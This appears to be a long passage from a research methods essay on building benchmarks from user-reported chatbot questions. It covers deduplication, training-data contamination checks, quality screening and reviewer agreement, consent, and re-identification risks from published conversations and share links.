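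A similarity threshold chosen on English pairs is likely to be too strict for English–Chinese pairs, so researchers should set a separate one using known translations. *WebFAQ* (2025), a collection of questions and answers from websites, kept candidate translations with a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 and reduced false matches by comparing only texts from the same site. Questionnaire answers can't be narrowed down in a similar way unless one bilingual participant reported both versions.

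Merging translations of the same question would usually be a mistake. A model can do much better in one language than in the other (see section 4), so the two versions can be different tests. Researchers should link the two versions so that they count as one need, but score models on both.

Templates cause the opposite problem, because they can make prompts with different purposes look almost the same. Many people copy a long prompt from the web and change only the end. Two 100-word prompts that share their first 95 words have a Jaccard overlap of 0.90 (94 of 104 two-word sequences), even if one ends by asking for a poem and the other for a cover letter. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one template in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations.

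*Fine-T2I* (2026), which collects prompts for image generators, chose embeddings over MinHash because filtering by word overlap can remove prompts that share a template but differ in meaning. Embeddings can also wrongly match such prompts. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested an embedding-based cache on shopping requests that followed one pattern but named different items, and every match the cache made was wrong.

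*Flipping the Dialogue* removed its near-duplicates. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead grouped WildChat prompts by their first 100 characters and kept at most five from each group, which limits any one template without removing it entirely. In URS, where each participant supplied only a few cases, it would also be practical to separate the template from the text the user wrote and compare only the user's text.

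### Overlap with training data

A duplicate inside the set gives one question extra weight. Overlap with training data is a different problem, because it can let a model score well from memory. Removing duplicates does not solve this second problem, since a model may have seen every question that remains.

The simplest check is to search the training text for long word sequences from each test question. Jaccard overlap is the wrong measure here. If a 2,000-word web page contains question A in full, their Jaccard overlap is only about 0.004, because the page has many other sequences. Broder's containment, |S(x) ∩ S(y)| / |S(x)|, divides the number of shared sequences by the number in the question alone, and gives 1. The sequences need to be long enough that they rarely match by chance, so a five-word question such as "Tell me what bitcoin is" can't be tested this way.

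Word matching also misses paraphrases. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that accepts similar words as matches, and lists 36 contaminated benchmark items that only this search flagged, each checked by hand. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) embedded several benchmarks and the training data of the open model Olmo 3. For each test item, it retrieved the closest training texts and checked whether any was a duplicate in meaning. Cosine similarities above 0.8 were rare, but a substantial share of the programming matches above that level were true duplicates. Checking more matches per item found more duplicates, so a search that checks only a few understates the overlap.

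Researchers should also test their duplicate check by planting known duplicates. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) screened its questions against existing benchmarks. It planted five copied questions, and the screening found all of them. Word-for-word copies are the easiest duplicates to catch, so planting paraphrases and translations too would be more informative.

Outsiders can't run these checks for most of the models tested on URS because the companies don't publish their training data. They can search an open collection of training data instead. A question that appears there is probably in other companies' data too, but a question that doesn't appear there may still be in theirs. User-reported cases can also enter training data because the participant had already sent the question to a chatbot company, which may train on its users' conversations, and because the URS researchers then published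 the dataset.

Training on data from the same source as a test may raise a model's score even if the model doesn't memorise individual questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* trained versions of one model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data and compared their answers with another model's on 500 questions from the same site. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, while scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Some of the gain may have come from repeated questions, which are common on the site.

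How much overlap matters depends on the request. Someone who asks how many litres there are in a gallon wants a remembered fact and doesn't care whether the model has seen the question before. Overlap matters more for problems such as the staircase puzzle from section 1, where a good score should reflect skill. Cookie-Bench rewrote its requests to make recall harder, but doing that in a user-reported set would discard the user's own wording. It is better to leave the questions as they are and report scores separately for those with and without a known match.

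## What counts as a low-quality case

Wang and colleagues had a third party read the URS submissions and filter out "low-quality cases". They don't define the phrase or report how often the reviewers agreed. Reviewers could reject a case as low-quality for at least five reasons, most of which don't make it useless as a test.

### Five meanings of low quality

| Problem | Invented example | What to do with the case |
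|---|---|---|
| Malformed | "Question: xxx", copied from the form's own template | Remove it |
| Impossible to answer | "Summarise the attached report", with no report | Restore the file; if that fails, remove the case unless the user never sent one |
| Harmful | A request for a message to frighten a former partner | Leave it out of the public set and test it separately, if at all |
| Too easy to tell models apart | "What is the capital of France?" | Keep it |
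| Badly expressed | "make email nicer landlord angry abt dog" | Keep it in the user's words |

A malformed case contains no request, so no answer to it can be better than another.

A case with missing context may still be usable, depending on where the context was lost. If the user gave the original chatbot a file but the questionnaire had no place for it, the tested models get a different task from the chatbot's, and the case is unusable. If the user forgot to attach the file, the tested models get the same task as the chatbot, and the case is a fair test as long as the judge knows that the right response is to ask for the file. *User-Centric Evaluation of LLMs*, the GitHub page for URS, lists a Chinese case that asks how helpful some model-generated content is but doesn't include the content. The page may have shortened the example, so readers can't tell whether the original prompt included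 the content.

A harmful request can be clear and answerable, but researchers remove it because publishing it could hurt someone or because they aren't testing how models refuse. Filtering by word list removes too much, since a parent whose child has swallowed sleeping tablets may use the same words as someone planning an overdose. Deleting both requests would remove a case in which a bad answer could do serious harm.

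Removing easy cases changes what the score measures. Suppose two models both average 9 on 60 easy cases, but average 7 and 5 on 40 harder ones. Over all 100 cases, they average 8.2 and 7.4. Removing the easy cases widens the gap from 0.8 to 2 points, which makes the better model easier to identify but exaggerates the difference a typical user would notice.

Readers can usually tell what a user wanted despite bad spelling, but vague wording can make it unclear. "MBTI test", another case on the GitHub page, could mean that the user wanted the model to give them a personality test, explain the test, or take it. It appears under "Use through APIs", a category that includes testing what models can do, so the user probably wanted the model to take the test. If researchers record what users wanted, they can keep many vague cases that a reviewer would reject on the wording alone.

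### Fixed rules

The easiest way to screen cases is to write rules that a program can apply. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) began with a million chatbot conversations and removed requests under 10 or over 3,000 tokens, conversations of more than five turns, non-English text, and toxic content. It also removed near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device.

Anyone can rerun such rules and count what each one removes, but a rule made for one purpose can remove good cases when it is used for another. *A User-Centric Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, the April version of the URS paper, prints seven English example cases. Four of them have seven words or fewer, including "Funny birthday message" and "Meals to make with chicken and cabbage", and would probably fall below WildBench's ten-token minimum. For a questionnaire, it would be safer for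 a program to remove only empty and garbled text and to pass very short requests to a person.

### Human review and agreement

Human reviewers need written criteria, with examples of cases to keep and cases to reject for each criterion. Otherwise one reviewer may reject a case for its spelling while another keeps it. Researchers can test the criteria by having two people review the same cases independently and comparing their decisions.

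Suppose two reviewers read 100 cases. Both keep 86, both reject 6, and each rejects 4 that the other keeps. They agree on 92% of cases, but much of that would happen by chance because each of them keeps 90% of what they read. If they rejected cases at random at those rates, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

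A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is 0.56 here, despite 92% agreement, because both reviewers rejected only 6 of the 14 cases that either of them rejected. Kappa can be unstable when rejections are very rare, so researchers should also publish the four counts behind it.

High agreement doesn't show that the decisions were right, since two reviewers can share a dislike of slang. Reviewers also need a "can't tell" option. If a screening form offers only "keep" and "reject", a reviewer who doesn't understand a question about virology may reject it as nonsense. When five annotators later compared pairs of answers to 400 URS questions, Wang and colleagues let them answer "cannot be determined" if they lacked the knowledge to judge. The annotators did so for 50 comparisons.

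### Scoring by a language model

Language models can apply written criteria to far more cases than people can read. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng et al., 2026) used this method to build a 7,400-case benchmark from more than 70,000 logged interactions with a Chinese AI assistant. One model picked out candidate cases in which the assistant had failed. Another rated each candidate from 1 to 5 on completeness, credibility, representativeness, severity and how well it matched the user's feedback. A candidate was kept if its mean rating was at least 4 and no rating was below 3, so ratings of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 2 would fail despite a mean of 4.4. Models then ran further checks on the remaining candidates, and human experts verified them.

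The dimensions on which cases are rated determine which kinds are kept. Rating cases for severity makes small annoyances, such as an answer that is a little too long, more likely to be dropped, even when the user's complaint is real and fully recorded.

For one of its three tasks, UXBench used only answers that users had explicitly disliked, because Hong and colleagues wanted difficult cases. They found only 65 explicit dislikes in a sample of about 40,000 sessions, so this method gives a lot of weight to the few people who press the dislike button. The URS questionnaire asked every participant how satisfied they were with each answer, so its builders could have assembled difficult cases without relying on volunteered complaints.

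### UXBench Pro

A dislike doesn't prove that the answer was bad, because the user may have asked for something unclear or impossible. Some of the same researchers tried to separate these situations in a sequel, *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, October 2026). They started with 71,221 sessions in which users had given explicit negative feedback and released 1,000 cases, or 1.4%.

| Stage | What the researchers removed or checked | Published result |
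|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | | 71,221 sessions |
| Cleaning | Duplicates, empty or very short turns, turns of only punctuation or emoji, failed speech recognition, requests for nothing, garbled text | No count |
| Safety and privacy | Matches with word lists for seven kinds of risk; identifying details | No count |
| Debate between models | Sessions in which the query, not the answer, may have been at fault | 58.5% kept, 7.6% marked low-value, 32.7% rejected, 1.1% lost to technical failures |
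| Balanced sampling | Surplus sessions from common kinds of task | No count |
| Human review | Safety and privacy problems | Raw agreement of 0.971 on safety |
| Release | | 1,000 cases |

In the debate, one model argued for keeping a session and three others criticised its argument. The critics considered whether the query was a meaningful challenge, whether the assistant's answer was deficient, and whether the session could distinguish stronger systems from weaker ones. Under a fixed rule applied to their votes, a session failed if any critic refuted it with high confidence, if at least two refuted it, or if several challenged it and none supported it.

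The critics considered all three questions together, so the 32.7% may include clear questions that they thought too easy and complaints that they thought unjustified, as well as ambiguous queries. They may have wrongly rejected some of those complaints, because language models tend to approve of answers that users disliked, as the same team had found with UXBench. Many complaints about style were still accepted. Verbosity, misread intent and incomplete work account for 63.8% of the released cases, and factual errors for only 6.8%. But without the same breakdown for the sessions that entered the debate, we can't tell whether the critics rejected complaints about style more often than complaints about facts.

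The missing counts also make it unclear which stage removed the most sessions. If cleaning and safety screening had removed nothing, the debate would have left about 41,700 sessions. The sampling rule capped common kinds of task and kept every session of the rare kinds, yet the release contains only 17 coding cases. That would be 0.04% of 41,700, which seems too low even for an assistant that people use mostly for chat and everyday questions. The pool was therefore probably much smaller before sampling, either because the earlier stages removed most of the sessions or because of a step that the paper doesn't describe. Limits on repeat users and on sessions without a user profile may explain some of the difference.

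Ten employees reviewed the sessions. The researchers arranged the sessions in a ring of groups and gave each annotator two neighbouring groups, so that two people read every session. The annotators received worked examples and did a calibration round, and they didn't see the user profiles or internal labels. They checked safety and privacy, but in most cases they didn't check whether the query was clear or the complaint was fair, so the models' decisions on those points seem to have been final.

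The 0.971 is raw agreement, not corrected for chance. If each annotator had flagged 5% of sessions as unsafe, kappa would be about 0.7. If each had flagged 1.5%, kappa would be about 0.02, because they would almost never have flagged the same session. Hong and colleagues excluded any session that either annotator flagged, which is sensible for safety and privacy, where missing a problem is worse than losing a good case. It would be a poor rule for quality, because if two reviewers each wrongly rejected a different 4% of the good cases, the set would lose 8% of them.

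### Two filters from 2024 that kept hard prompts

WildBench and Arena-Hard, both from 2024, also selected difficult questions from real conversations, but they used models' assessments of the questions instead of users' dislikes.

After applying the fixed rules for WildBench, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus rate the difficulty of each task on a five-point scale. They dropped tasks that all three rated "easy" or "very easy", then sampled 1,500 of the rest so that the mix of task categories resembled that of the original conversations. Human reviewers, using GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of what each user wanted, removed nonsensical tasks and checked that the others were challenging and varied. This review cut nearly a third of the sample, leaving 1,024 tasks, but Lin and colleagues did not publish a breakdown of the reasons.

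The Arena-Hard filter was much stricter. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) took 200,000 prompts from the Chatbot Arena website and removed duplicates, longer conversations and non-English text. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six qualities and topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five. They drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics to make a set of 500.

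A prompt could lack at most one of the seven qualities and still pass. "Who was the president of the US in 1975" has four, according to the paper's labels, so it fails even though it is clear, answerable and the sort of thing people ask. A request for comforting words to send to a friend would probably fail too, because it needs neither technical accuracy nor specialist knowledge. In a sample of 75,000 prompts that GPT-3.5 labelled, 17.9% had six or more qualities. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favour technical subjects, and Lin and colleagues report that coding and debugging make up more than 57% of Arena-Hard.

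Li and colleagues checked GPT-4 Turbo's labels on 200 prompts against the majority vote of three other models and found 85.6% agreement. Always giving the more common answer for each quality would produce roughly 68% agreement, judging by the GPT-3.5 labels. But the comparison involved no people, so it can't show whether users would consider these prompts the better ones.

WildBench mainly made the tasks within each category harder, while Arena-Hard also changed which subjects the test covered. Both used models from 2023 and 2024 to rate difficulty, so many of the prompts may no longer separate the leading models of late 2026.

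### Does screening distort the sample?

The main objection to screening is that it selects cases partly by what reviewers like, so the finished set no longer represents what people ask, even if every case in it is real. If reviewers prefer long, precise, technical questions, the set will consist of those, and a high score on it will be weak evidence that a model can write a good birthday message.

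Defenders of screening reply that bad cases only add noise, and Li and colleagues have some evidence for this. They tested how well Arena-Hard and two random samples of 500 prompts from the same website reproduced the website's ranking of 20 models, which is based on visitors' votes. Although Arena-Hard consists largely of technical questions and the votes were on ordinary traffic, its rank correlation was 94.7%, against 64.7% and 72.5% for the random samples. It also separated 80.5% of model pairs with confidence, against 74.7% and 76.3%.

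That is a good reason to screen if the goal is to rank models overall. It is weaker evidence about unanswerable cases, because the filter removed easy, vague and unanswerable prompts together, and any of these could have caused the poor results. A model also judged the responses to the random samples, and it may be less reliable on casual requests than on technical ones. A set that ranks models correctly overall can still rank them incorrectly for advice or letter-writing.

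The claim about noise also holds only if unanswerable cases affect all models alike. Suppose 50 cases out of 1,000 have lost their attachments. If the models' scores on them are random, a true gap of 0.20 points shrinks only to about 0.19. But suppose one model asks for the missing file and the other invents a summary of it. The URS judge's instructions set 3 to 4 points for a harmless answer that doesn't meet the user's requirements, so the model that asks might get 3. The judge can't check the invented summary against the file and might give it 6. Those 50 cases would then move the overall gap by 0.15 points in favour of the model that invented the summaries, which is more than the 0.02 points that separated Claude 3 Opus from Qwen-max in URS.

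Cases that lost their context can reward the wrong behaviour, which is a stronger reason to remove or repair them than the noise they add. This reason doesn't apply to easy or badly worded cases, which a judge can score properly.

### The scored subset of URS

Professional problems make up 29% of the full URS dataset (528 of 1,846 cases) but about 39% of the scored subset (404 cases). Wang and colleagues say only that people had examined the scored cases, so the difference alone doesn't establish that the examiners preferred technical questions.

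Most of the shift comes instead from the subset's mix of languages. By the estimate in section 4, only about 200 of the scored cases are in English, so the subset contains practically all of the 832 Chinese cases but only a fifth of the 1,014 English ones. Professional problems are 42% of the Chinese cases and 18% of the English ones. Keeping every Chinese case and a random fifth of the English ones would by itself have raised the share of professional problems to about 37%, which accounts for roughly four-fifths of the increase.

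The rest comes from an uneven selection among the English cases:

| Intent | English cases in the full set | Scored (estimate) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text Assistant | 81 | 39 | 48% |
| Solve Professional Problem | 180 | 56 | 31% |
| Factual QA | 374 | 60 | 16% |
| Ask for Advice | 175 | 22 | 13% |
| Seek Creativity | 121 | 14 | 12% |
| Leisure | 83 | 8 | 10% |

(The 180 includes 14 cases that the April version labelled as use through an API. Adding all 28 API cases to that version's 500 professional problems gives exactly the later total of 528.)

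It is hard to believe that four-fifths of the English cases were of low quality while almost none of the Chinese ones were, especially as both sets had passed the third-party review. The researchers may have had less time to check reference answers in English. But that wouldn't explain why they kept nearly half of the text requests and only about an eighth of the requests for advice. Those differences are too large to be chance and could reflect the examiners' preferences.

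Even the size of the subset is uncertain, because the paper's counts by intent add up to 1,030, not the stated 1,024. If we count the GitHub page's 26 API cases as professional problems, its counts match the paper's for five of the six intents and differ by one case for the sixth. The paper's breakdown therefore seems to describe the older subset with one case removed. The researchers may have removed six more to reach 1,024 without updating the breakdown.

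### What to publish

Anyone building a user-reported set should publish the screening criteria with examples of cases kept and rejected. They should also state how many people reviewed the cases, which languages and subjects the reviewers knew, and what they could see while deciding. Reviewing all 1,846 URS cases twice, at a minute per review, would take about 62 hours, so measuring agreement between reviewers on the whole set is practical. For a larger set, a random sample would be enough. If a language model does the screening, people should check some of its rejections as well as the cases it keeps.

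The builder should also publish how many cases each stage removed, by reason and by group of participants. Readers of the URS paper would have learned more from the numbers of English and Chinese cases in the scored subset than from the statement that people had examined the cases. Where consent and safety allow, labeling easy and badly worded cases is better than deleting them, because others can then calculate scores with and without them.

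Counting rejections by group can reveal unfair criteria early enough to fix them. Suppose reviewers reject 36 of 300 cases from people writing in a second language and 12 of 300 from native speakers. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The builder should reread the 36 and restore any whose only fault is the wording.

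## Consent, personal information and re-identification

A case can be genuine, clear and useful and still be unfit to publish, because readers could work out whom it concerns.

### What identifies a person

Names, email addresses and phone numbers are direct identifiers, because each can identify a person by itself. Jobs, towns, illnesses and dates are indirect identifiers. Each fits many people, but a few together may fit only one. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known estimate that a US postcode, a birth date and a gender together single out 87% of Americans.

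Conversations with chatbots also contain facts about other people. Someone who asks what their father's blood test means is sharing information about the father's health, and someone who wants help answering a landlord's email may paste in the landlord's name and address.

Whether a detail identifies someone depends on what else is public. Wang and colleagues print one case in which a participant gives their cat's age and unusual name. Most readers couldn't identify the participant from these details alone, but if the participant also posts pictures of the cat under that name, the name could lead readers to their account.

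### One message, four checks

Suppose a participant reports this invented message:

> Make this politer: Dear Dr Lindqvist, I'm the only physio at the Aldermouth clinic and I can't cover May's shifts again while she has chemo. Ring 07700 900142 or write to marta.hale@example.com. Marta Hale

The table shows what might be left of the email if researchers applied four checks in turn.

| Check | What the email might say afterwards |
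|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Dear Dr Lindqvist, I'm the only physio at the Aldermouth clinic and I can't cover May's shifts again while she has chemo. Ring [phone] or write to [email]. Marta Hale |
| Name detection | Dear Dr [name], I'm the only physio at the [place] clinic and I can't cover May's shifts again while she has chemo. Ring [phone] or write to [email]. [name] |
| Model-based review | Dear Dr [name], I'm a physio at a clinic and I can't cover a colleague's shifts again while she has chemo. Ring [phone] or write to [email]. [name] |
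| Human review | Dear Dr [name], I work at a clinic and I can't cover a colleague's shifts again while she is ill. Ring [phone] or write to [email]. [name] |

Pattern matching looks for text with a fixed format, such as eleven digits starting with 0 or an @ sign followed by a domain. It is fast and gives the same result every time. It would miss a phone number written out in words, and it might delete an order number that happens to have the same format as a phone number.

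Name detection uses a program trained on labelled text to mark words that probably refer to people, places or organisations. Here it missed the name May, treating it as the month. Nearly half of the URS cases are in Chinese, which is harder in one respect because it has no capital letters to set names apart.

In model-based review, researchers ask a language model which details in a message could identify someone. A good model can tell from "while she has chemo" that May is a person, and that "the only physio" can refer to only one person. But if the model runs on another company's servers, the researchers have sent that company the unedited message.

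A human reviewer may also notice that the chemotherapy is private information about someone else. But reviewers can't know every detail that could identify a person. A reviewer in Beijing, for example, is unlikely to know how many clinics Aldermouth has. Dr Lindqvist would probably recognise even the last version, and May might too. They already know about the shifts, but they would learn that Marta asked a chatbot for help with the email. If the dataset also shows which cases came from the same participant, they could read everything else she reported.

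The last edit also changes the test. Refusing to cover for a colleague with cancer takes more tact than refusing to cover for one described only as ill, so a model that would sound heartless responding to the original might do well on the edited version.

Wang and colleagues don't report how many cases their third-party reviewers had to edit or what those reviewers counted as personal. Checking only a sample gives limited reassurance. If 16 of the 1,846 cases still contained a name, a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 6% of the time. Researchers can also test the reviewers by planting cases with invented names and illnesses and counting how many the reviewers catch.

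### Re-identification without names

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. An AI system had conducted the interviews. It had asked the 125 scientists among the participants to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned a publication, and used language models with web search to link six of them to specific works. Some of these works were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the choice. The model also assigned high confidence to a seventh match, but Li rejected it because the project was probably still under review. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

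The scientists' descriptions of their work were enough to identify them, since few people share the same combination of topic, method and result. Being identified could harm some of them. Li reports that interviewees had criticised colleagues, admitted doubts about their own technical skills, or described uses of AI that an employer or journal might forbid.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own system on 33 of the same 125 interviews. It named 11 people and refused or gave no answer for the other 22 interviews. They checked the matches by hand and judged nine right and two wrong, but acknowledge that they can't fully verify them. Their count of nine is higher than Li's six mostly because they tried more interviews, as the success rates are close (27% of the interviews tried, against 25% for Li).

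Lermen and colleagues had firmer evidence from 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers already knew who they were. After the researchers removed names, account handles and personal links, the system identified 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for 86. (These counts leave one user unaccounted for.) The researchers point out that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are easier to identify than most. They also cite a study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, so success depends heavily on the kind of text.

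A typical URS participant contributed only two or three short questions and is much less exposed than a forum user with years of comments. Nobody could identify a person from the question "Tell me what bitcoin is". URS also reduces exposure by keeping only the first valid question and discarding later messages, where much of the disclosure would happen. In Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, Li observes that people reveal themselves gradually and may not realise how much they have shared.

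Pasted text is the exception, because a participant who asks for help with a conference abstract or a job advert submits something that may later appear online almost word for word, beside their name. Li cites earlier work that linked ChatGPT logs to published articles containing machine-written text. A participant's text can appear online years after the dataset is released, so a case that nobody can trace at release may become traceable.

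### Anthropic's reply

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release, suggesting that it take down the dataset, at least temporarily, and ask participants for consent again. The company replied that participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". According to Li, Anthropic then clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. A company spokesperson told Northeastern University that Anthropic had not attributed any response to an individual, and that it follows rigorous de-identification procedures when people expect anonymity.

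Li doubts that participants understood the risk. The interviewer's script for the general workforce, a separate group from the scientists, included a promise that nothing people shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Many people would take that to mean that nobody could identify them.

Anthropic's reply is a good answer to the charge that it published the interviews without permission, but a weaker answer to Li's concern. Scientists can withhold their names, but the interviewer first asks them to describe their research, which they can hardly avoid doing.

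### What URS participants agreed to

In the notice described in section 2, Wang and colleagues also asked participants to leave out personal information, and promised to check for it again before publishing the data for research. They are therefore obliged to clean the data, since a participant could reasonably have left in a doubtful detail, expecting the researchers to catch it.

The notice clearly covers publishing a participant's own question in a research dataset, but less clearly covers everything people can now do with it. Wang and colleagues released URS under an Apache License, which allows commercial use, and they list training models among its possible uses. A participant who agreed to research may not have expected a company to train a product on their birthday message. Researchers could avoid this mismatch by choosing a licence that fits the notice, or by saying in the notice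 that anyone may use the data for any purpose.

Participants also can't consent for other people. Marta can agree to publish her own email, but not the facts in it about May's cancer. Asking May would be right in principle but is rarely practical, since the researchers would have to contact her and tell her what Marta had written. It is usually better to remove such facts or drop the case.

Some uses of the data were hard to foresee when participants consented. In February 2024, few would have considered that someone might soon pay a dollar or two to have an AI agent try to identify them. Researchers can't list every future use, but they can tell participants that re-identification may become easier and that published data can't, in practice, be withdrawn.

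The printed notice doesn't mention withdrawal. A participant who changed their mind before the release could have asked the researchers to delete their cases. After the release, the researchers could remove the cases from later versions, but not from copies that others had downloaded.

Researchers can make even early deletion impossible by trying to protect donors' identities. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse the students' ChatGPT histories mentioned in section 4. Their consent form said that students could withdraw at any time, but also that the researchers could not delete a donated history on request because they had kept no link between donors and data. In practice, students could withdraw only before they uploaded their histories. Keeping no link meant that someone who stole the data would find no list of donors, but also that a student who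 remembered a painful conversation a week after uploading it could not have it deleted.

A random code would let most participants withdraw their cases without the researchers knowing whose they were. The form would generate the code, show it to the participant, and store it with their cases but not with their name or email address. To withdraw, a participant would send the code, and the researchers would delete the matching records. Participants who lost their codes could not withdraw this way.

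Ammari and colleagues also told students that they might share de-identified data "in aggregated form". They now plan to release the full de-identified dataset after further checks. It includes a user ID, a time and the text of each message, which most people would not call aggregated data.

### Data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Under Recital 26, one of the regulation's explanatory notes, researchers deciding whether someone is identifiable must consider every means that they or anyone else would be reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time required and the technology available. If no such means could identify a person, the data is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

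The result of this test can therefore change even if the text doesn't. Matching an interview to a thesis used to require an expert who had the time. Now that it takes four minutes and costs $0.50, it is much harder to argue that nobody is reasonably likely to try. Replacing names with codes isn't enough either while somebody holds a key that connects the codes to people.

Researchers don't always need consent under the GDPR, which also recognises other grounds for research. When they do rely on consent, it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. Recital 33 lets people consent to broad areas of scientific research, since researchers often can't describe every later study in advance. Health information has extra protection, and researchers usually need explicit consent or a specific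 research exemption to use it.

People also have a right to a copy of the data that an organisation holds about them. The European donors in section 4 used data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories. The right extends to people whom a user mentions, so May could ask what a dataset contains about her. Under Article 11, researchers who can't tell which records are about a person don't have to collect more information just to answer a request. But if the person supplies something that identifies their records, such as a participant-held code, the researchers must answer.

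The GDPR may not have applied to URS. Some participants were in Europe, but the researchers worked in Beijing and Montréal, and the regulation covers organisations outside the EU only in certain situations.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, is stricter about publication. Under Article 25, an organisation may not make personal information public without the person's separate consent to that specific act. The printed URS form has a notice about publication but does not separately ask people to agree to it. This omission would matter only if a published case contained personal information, so the quality of the second check matters legally as well as practically. The law also requires new consent if the purpose changes, and it exempts anonymised information only if nobody can identify a person from it or reverse the anonymisation.

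### Share links

The share links that Wang and colleagues recommended are useful evidence (see section 3), but each link creates a second copy of the conversation that the researchers don't control.

In mid-2025, journalists at Fast Company found thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Morris (2025), in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*, reports that the conversations did not directly identify users, but that several contained details that would help someone identify them. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* gives the number as almost 4,500 and mentions discussions of mental health.

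These users had ticked a box to make their chats discoverable. OpenAI at first called the labelling "sufficiently clear", but later removed the option and began working to get the pages removed from search results. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the feature had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to". In *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*, Willison (2025) agrees that many users had exposed their chats by accident.

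Other chatbots had similar problems. Fortune (2025) reports that Grok's share function carried no warning that chats could become public, and that many users of Meta's AI app didn't realise that sharing a chat would post it to a public feed. In July 2026, shared conversations with Anthropic's Claude also appeared in Google's results. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets (Nolan, 2026). Researchers should screen for keys and passwords as well as personal information, because publishing a wallet key can cost its owner money even if it doesn't identify them.

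According to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026), Anthropic said that it does not give search engines a list of shared chats and that a chat becomes searchable only after someone posts its link where a search engine can find it. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* says that each page includes an instruction for search engines not to list it, but warns that some may ignore the instruction and that archive sites may keep copies. It advises users to "treat a public link as public".

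Most URS cases came from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, anyone who has a link from a personal account can open it, and the link can't be limited to one recipient and doesn't expire. If the same rules applied in 2024, a participant's URS link may still work unless they have deleted the link, the conversation or the account. It also shows the whole conversation as it stood when they made the link, including the later messages that the researchers discarded.

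Removing a name from a question may not prevent re-identification if the participant shared the conversation through a link. While the original page is still online and in a search engine's results, anyone who searches for the remaining words of an unusually worded question may find the page, with the name in it. Researchers who accept links should therefore copy what they need, record any evidence that the conversation is genuine, and then ask the participant to delete the link. They should never publish the links.

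### What each protection costs the test

| Protection | What it leaves exposed | What it costs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names on the participant's device | Indirect identifiers and life events | Little, unless the name matters to the request |
| Rewriting questions with a local model | Unusual facts that the rewritten question still needs | The user's own wording |
| Coarse demographics | The text itself | Little; less detailed comparisons between groups |
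| Restricted access | Text that approved researchers can read | Fewer people can check the cases or run the test |
| No release of raw text | Combinations of labels and demographics | Outsiders can't run the test at all |

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a script to remove direct identifiers on each donor's own device, so a thief who broke into the researchers' storage would not find those identifiers. But the researchers can't see what the script removed, so they can't repair its mistakes. If it removed "Hale" from "Is Hale a good name for a pub?", the question would be unanswerable and they couldn't restore the name.

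Invented names usually do less damage to a test than placeholders. A model that receives "Dear Dr [name]" may treat the email as a template and leave more gaps for the user to fill, whereas "Dear Dr Sandberg" keeps the request natural. Invented names also give some protection if the program misses a real name, because readers can't tell which names are real. Replacements have to be consistent and preserve anything about the original name that affects the answer, such as the language it comes from.

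Hong and colleagues went much further for UXBench Pro. A rule-based scanner searched for twelve classes of personal information, and then a small model rewrote every query to remove any remaining identifying details while keeping the user's intent. The model ran on their own computers, so no outside company saw the text. However, a model asked to rewrite "make email nicer landlord angry abt dog" may well return a tidy sentence, and the test would then no longer show how models handle a hurried request. It also isn't clear whether the rewriting covered the earlier messages that accompany 63.2% of the cases.

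Using coarse demographics takes little away from the test, because the tested models don't normally need to know a user's age or job. But several coarse facts can still add up to a distinctive profile. Hong and colleagues describe each user by seven broad categories, including age, region and education. These allow 30,000 possible profiles for 1,000 cases, so many users may have a profile that no one else in the set shares. The risk of identification is still limited, because thousands of people outside the set may share the same profile, and few outsiders would know how often someone presses the dislike button. Country could matter more in URS. If one of the 23 countries had only one participant, publishing the country beside each case would show that all the cases from there came from the same person.

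Times need the same care. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test built from shopping logs, replaces user IDs with random ones and groups exact times into broad periods. For a questionnaire, the month of a conversation is usually precise enough.

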